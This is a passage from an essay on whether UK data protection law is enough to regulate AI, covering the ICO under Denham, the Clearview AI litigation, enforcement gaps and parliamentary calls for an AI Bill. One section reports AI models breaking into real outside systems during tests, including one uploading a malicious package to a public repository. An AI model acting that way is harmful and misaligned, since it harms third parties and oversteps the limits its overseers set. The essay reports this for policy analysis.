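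The certification Denham had hoped for made less progress. The ICO approved its first three sets of certification criteria in August 2021, but they covered the disposal of IT equipment, age checks and children's online services. None was the kind of sector-wide scheme for fair AI decisions that she had described to MPs.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copied photographs of people from websites and social media into a database that its customers could search with facial recognition. The ICO began investigating it with the Australian regulator in 2020. In November 2021, in the last days of Denham's term, the ICO announced a provisional fine of just over £17 million.

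Edwards, her successor, set the final fine at £7.5 million in May 2022, less than half the provisional figure. The ICO also issued an enforcement notice ordering Clearview to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it held. Clearview appealed, arguing that the ICO had no jurisdiction over it.

The First-tier Tribunal overturned Clearview's fine in October 2023. As DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) explains, Clearview served only law enforcement and national security agencies outside the UK and EU, and their contractors. The tribunal held that this put the company's processing outside the GDPR's scope.

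The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. Part of the dispute was whether Clearview's work related to monitoring people's behaviour, which can bring a foreign company under the GDPR. According to DAC Beachcroft, the tribunal decided that the company collecting the data did not have to be the one doing the monitoring. A firm that builds a database that its clients use to monitor people can therefore fall under the law even if it monitors nobody itself. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) confirmed that the ICO had jurisdiction and sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide the rest of the appeal.

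Clearview received permission to go to the Court of Appeal on 19 December 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). More than three and a half years after the fine, the tribunals had settled only whether the ICO could act, not whether Clearview had broken the rules. The Upper Tribunal's ruling supports Denham's claim that existing law applies to AI companies, even foreign ones, but a company that can afford to appeal can delay the consequences for years.

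### Resources and enforcement

Denham told MPs in 2018 that she needed resources more than powers. The ICO grew from just under 500 staff to more than 800 during her term. By the end of it, she was asking for compulsory audits and legal gateways for regulators to share information, as well as money. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* cites her evidence that these measures would stop technology companies from playing one regulator off against another.

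Some critics think the ICO was also unwilling to use the powers it had. In *How the UK is getting AI regulation right*, Gikay (2023), a law lecturer at Brunel University, supported the UK's plan to regulate AI through existing laws and regulators. In another post that year, Gikay accused the ICO of giving big technology companies a free pass. The ICO had received 62,688 complaints over about two years and imposed 59 fines, fewer than one for every 1,000 complaints. In 2022–23 it found more than 25 infringements by Google UK and responded only with advice.

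The ratio of fines to complaints is a crude measure because many complaints are about matters that may not deserve a fine, such as a late reply to a request for data. The comparison with other countries is more troubling. Gikay counted about 50 ICO fines between 2018 and 2022, compared with 228 in Italy and 606 in Germany between 2018 and 2021. Germany has a separate authority for each state, which may explain part of its total, but Italy has a single national regulator. Gikay also warned, in line with Denham's own argument about trust, that weak enforcement by her office could make people refuse to share their data.

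Regulators still say that resources are the main constraint. In February 2026, the ICO, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the communications regulator Ofcom gave evidence to a parliamentary committee on human rights. Computer Weekly reports that regulators told the committee they largely had the legal powers to deal with discrimination by AI but lacked the capacity, so much of their enforcement was reactive.

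Reactive enforcement depends on complaints. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported that the ICO faced a threat of legal action that summer over claims that it had ignored thousands of them. Critics compared its new system for sorting complaints to a "digital bin".

The ICO's established policy is to reserve formal action for the breaches likely to do the most harm and to deal with the rest through advice. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it works only if staff can recognise a serious case. A complaint from one refused loan applicant may look minor even if the same model has wrongly refused hundreds of others. If the ICO sets that complaint aside, it may not find out about the other refusals.

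## Is data protection law enough for the risks of AI?

Denham's office, the ICO, accepted that data protection law could not settle every question about AI. In the same 2017 submission that opposed regulating AI as a discrete topic, it told the Lords that "the law only takes us so far". It gave the example of empathic computing, in which software infers a person's mood from their vocabulary, their typing and the pictures they look at longest, and then chooses content to match. The ICO thought that ordinary compliance steps could deal with the software's processing of personal data, but that whether companies should be reading people's moods at all was a wider ethical question.

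The submission said that data protection law works well when information is about individuals and affects those individuals, but that technology's broader social effects go beyond this. Denham used a Venn diagram to make a similar point to MPs. For questions outside her powers, she had looked to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was supposed to look for gaps in regulation, but the government closed the Centre's advisory board in 2023 and renamed what remained in 2024.

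### Where Denham wanted more law

In an Opinion in October 2019, Denham concluded that data protection law already applied to police use of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist. But she also called on the government to introduce more specific rules in a statutory and binding code of practice. The general law left each force to work out when scanning a crowd was strictly necessary.

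In August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case that Ed Bridges brought over the force's use of facial recognition. The court held that the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that the force's impact assessment was deficient. Existing law was therefore strong enough to defeat an unlawful use of AI. But it took a determined claimant to get the ruling, which came nearly three years after the police first scanned his face in 2017.

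A code for one police technology is in some tension with Denham's technology-neutral principles, but it is closer to her practice. She also oversaw a statutory code on the design of online services for children, which turned general data protection principles into specific standards. She seems to have wanted a general law with binding codes under it for the riskiest uses.

In November 2023, Denham testified before a Canadian parliamentary committee on Bill C-27, which would have created a new privacy law, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), and an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). In her opening statement, republished by openparliament.ca, she said that the CPPA lacked enforceable accountability and did not require privacy impact assessments, which left Canada "alarmingly behind peer nations" in governing technologies such as AI. She also objected that the bill did not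 cover charities or political parties.

These criticisms concerned the privacy half of the bill and were not a call for a tougher AI statute. When an MP asked Denham to compare AIDA with the EU's AI Act, she described the European law at length but did not give an opinion on the Canadian one, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #99 for Industry, Science and Technology*. Her evidence suggests that her position had always depended on a law as strong as the GDPR. Canada did not have one, so she did not tell Canadians that existing law was sufficient.

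Denham wanted data protection law to have strong remedies. "Fines are so 20th century," she told the committee, and large platforms could treat them as a cost of doing business. She preferred orders to stop processing data or to destroy data collected illegally, which might force a company to give up a model built on that data. As Commissioner, she had made a government department delete voice recordings it had collected unlawfully, and she thought other departments learned more from that than they would have from a fine.

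Denham's view seems to have changed on one point. According to openparliament.ca, when she discussed the AI safety summit the UK had hosted at Bletchley Park that month, she said the world would need "an international solution" for AI, as it has for civil aviation, at least at the level of principles and standards. Aviation law is specific to its technology, and regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. In 2018 Denham had been answering questions about biased and opaque decisions, but by 2023 governments were discussing how to test the most powerful models, which the GDPR barely covers.

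### Harm to groups

Kristen Thomasen, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, gave the same Canadian committee, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, an example of harm that extends beyond individuals. Frontline workers at an eating disorder clinic voted to form a union, and a chatbot then replaced them. The workers lost their jobs, but Thomasen also saw a collective harm to them and to others thinking of organising. Patients were left with an impersonal and ill-equipped service.

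Under the GDPR, the patients would have strong rights over what they typed into the chatbot, because it would be health data. The workers would have almost no rights that mattered, because the clinic did not need to analyse their personal data to replace them. Rights to access or correct their data would not have helped.

Defenders of the existing framework can reply that employment law exists for this purpose, and that data protection does more for groups than critics allow. A DPIA must consider risks to people's rights and freedoms generally, including discrimination. In the loan example, the regulator could act on the higher refusal rate among recent arrivals without waiting for any one of them to prove unfair treatment. This is a good answer for groups of people whose data the system has processed, but it fails for the next group of workers, who may decide not to form a union.

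### Systems that use no personal data

A company's model might set rents for 2,000 vacant flats using only their size, location and past vacancy rates. If it raised every rent by 5%, all the future tenants would pay more, but the company would have processed no information about them. Data protection law's principles of fairness and transparency would therefore not apply, and the ICO would have nothing to investigate. The same gap in the law is far more serious when a model helps to design a dangerous pathogen from biological data.

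Denham would answer that other regulators cover such cases. The competition authority might act if landlords were using the rent model to fix prices, and safety regulators deal with laboratories and medical devices. This was part of her argument against an AI regulator, and it is reasonable so long as somebody checks that the regulators' remits leave no gaps. Computer Weekly counts at least 13 UK regulators with responsibilities for AI, none of them dedicated to it.

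### Developers and deployers

The organisation that uses an AI system often knows less about it than the company that built it. The lender in the loan example might buy a credit tool built on a foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data and adapted by other companies for their own purposes. The supplier's contract might make the lender responsible for using the tool lawfully. As controller, the lender would have to carry out the DPIA and explain refusals, even though it had never seen the training data and could not change the model.

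The ICO has tried to shift some responsibility from organisations that use AI back to its developers. A developer that trains a model on personal data is usually a controller for that training, as Onfido probably was when it used its clients' images. The law firm Slaughter and May's *ICO gen AI consultation response 5 things you need to know* notes the regulator's view that developers' overarching decisions can affect how a model later operates. Developers who release a model openly should also plan for losing control over its use, according to *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models* by the DRCF, a forum of UK digital regulators that includes the ICO.

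But a developer can escape the controller's duties at the point where the harm occurs. If the lender runs the model on its own computers, the developer may never handle the applicants' data or decide why the lender uses it. The GDPR imposes no general duty on software makers. Recital 78 says only that producers "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account. Better enforcement would not close this gap, because it comes from the design of the law.

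### Dangerous capabilities and loss of control

In September 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it did not find that they had tried to conceal anything in these cases.

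Data protection law could apply to parts of such an incident. If a model entered a company's system and copied customer records, the company would normally have to report the breach to the ICO within 72 hours and might have to show that its security had been adequate. The ICO could also ask whether the AI developer was a controller for the copied records because it had designed the test. The developer could answer that it never meant to process them.

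The malicious package is harder to bring under data protection law, because uploading it need not involve personal data and the danger comes when somebody installs it. The GDPR also does not set standards for isolating a model during tests or limit how good at hacking a model may become. Developers train foundation models on personal data, which gives the ICO some power over nearly all of them. But it would need to find a data protection failing before it could order a developer to stop, and a model could be dangerous even if its developer had a lawful basis for using every item in its training data.

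The ICO considers AI agents to be within its reach. Skadden's *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers* (2026) summarises the ICO's January analysis, in which the regulator said that agents must meet existing rules, including those on security and data minimisation. The ICO has since questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, about recent incidents. Data protection also overlaps with cybersecurity. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* that the ICO warned that attackers may be able to extract training data from models, including passwords and keys that would let them into other systems.

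MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee think this leaves too much uncovered. Their report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. For example, the government has no statutory power to gain access to models. The committee also identifies gaps in enforceable containment, mandatory incident reporting and the power to stop a dangerous system. Extending the definition of personal data would not close any of these gaps.

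### The Joint Committee's call for an AI Bill

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, spent over a year examining whether existing law protected people from AI. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". The committee found that no single body co-ordinated AI regulation, and that developers had far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems.

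The committee asked for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. It wanted Parliament to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate others according to risk, with strong sanctions. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee's 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers and a ban on emotion inference. The ban would settle a question about empathic computing that the ICO had raised nine years earlier and left to ethicists.

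Not all of the evidence supports a new statute, however. The committee's summary highlights sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and face scanning in public places. These normally involve information about identifiable people, so data protection law applies to most such cases. Someone who makes a deepfake for purely private use may, however, fall under an exemption for household activity. The ICO is already investigating X and xAI over the Grok chatbot's potential to generate sexualised images.

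These examples show a failure to prevent harm more clearly than a gap in scope. The committee's better argument is that people often do not know AI has affected them, so they cannot complain, and that having many regulators makes redress harder to find. A single regulator might help with that, but it too would need money and technical staff, which the ICO has lacked.

Alex Sobel, chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, said that nowhere in the world had an approach to AI that was "fit for purpose" (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Denham had used the same phrase in 2017 to praise the principles of data protection.

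The government's response was due by 14 November but had not appeared by 1 December, when campaigners published Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). The AI legislation promised earlier would have left out much of the committee's agenda. In a UK Parliament transcript, a witness told a committee that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". Ministers have meanwhile turned to the existing regulator, the ICO. In January 2026 two secretaries of state asked it for a plan to enable safe AI-powered innovation, and the ICO (2026) replied in May with proposals that included a code of practice on AI.

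### The case for building on data protection law

Data protection law does not depend on a definition of AI, which McDougall saw as the difficulty in regulating AI separately. A lender cannot escape the law by claiming that its credit model is ordinary statistics and not AI, because the legal test is whether the model uses personal data. Courts already interpret the law, and a regulator can act under it now.

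Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer who appeared alongside Denham, said that Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) did not define the "high-impact" systems it would regulate. Companies would have faced fines of up to $10 million or 3% of gross revenue for breaking regulations that had not yet been written. Sookman preferred the British approach of using existing agencies, with a central body to set standards and fill gaps. Bill C-27, which contained both AIDA and the privacy reforms that Denham wanted to strengthen, died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Combining the reforms with a contested AI statute had not helped them pass.

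The ICO's work with foundation model developers is the best recent evidence for relying on existing law. Stan reports that in 2025 the ICO set up a programme to supervise 11 companies, which it chose for their share of the UK market, their risk of breaking the rules and their use of higher-risk training data. It paused its work with xAI when it opened the Grok investigation. In October 2026 it announced that the other ten, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI, had made or promised changes. The ICO obtained these results without a new statute, from a group that includes most of the leading American developers and a Chinese one.

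DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports that the changes the ICO secured include clearer information about how the companies use personal data, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. The ICO expects every developer to identify a lawful basis for training and to show that its safeguards materially reduce risk. These measures are useful for privacy but do little about a model's ability to break into computers.

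The promises are probably not legally binding. Poireault reports that the ICO is monitoring progress and will intervene where organisations expose people to avoidable harm, but mentions no formal order to the ten companies or undertaking by them. The UK GDPR binds the companies regardless, so the ICO could still take action against one that broke both its promises and the law. Because the announcement groups changes already made with changes still to come, outsiders will find it hard to tell how much has improved.

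In the announcement, the ICO also acknowledged that current methods of training foundation models make it technically difficult to comply with data protection law, and it is raising the problem with the government. The problem is clearest with sensitive data. Developers who collect text from across the web will inevitably gather details of people's health, religion or sex lives, and none of the GDPR's conditions for using such data fits model training neatly, as Jameson explains in *Mind the gap*.

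European regulators have suggested a way round this in draft guidelines. Incidental collection might fall outside the strict ban, case by case, if the developer did not intend it, could not easily have foreseen it, took steps to prevent the data from spreading, and was doing something similar to what a search engine does. The comparison with a search engine seems a stretch for a chatbot. Denham's argument also has a problem here even though data protection law plainly applies to the training of foundation models, because regulators are having to negotiate how much of that law developers can obey.

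### The EU's two laws

The EU kept the GDPR and added an AI Act in 2024. Denham described the Act to the Canadian committee as a product safety law that sorts systems by risk and gives individuals no rights. That was roughly true of the draft, but the final Act includes a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems. It also bans a few uses, including emotion recognition at work and in schools unless it is for medical or safety reasons.

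Credit scoring counts as high-risk under the Act. Before any lender uses a scoring model, the company that develops it will have to check its training data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. This directly addresses the problem of developers passing responsibility to deployers. But the EU postponed these duties in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as credit scoring, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

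Until then, Europeans denied loans by an algorithm will still rely mainly on the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment, much as Denham would have expected. The postponement shows that passing an AI law does not guarantee quick protection, but the law's duties may still be needed.

The UK compares less favourably with the EU on the most powerful AI models. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the authorities, whether or not personal data is involved. The UK has no equivalent duties, and its AI Security Institute depends on developers' co-operation to test their models.
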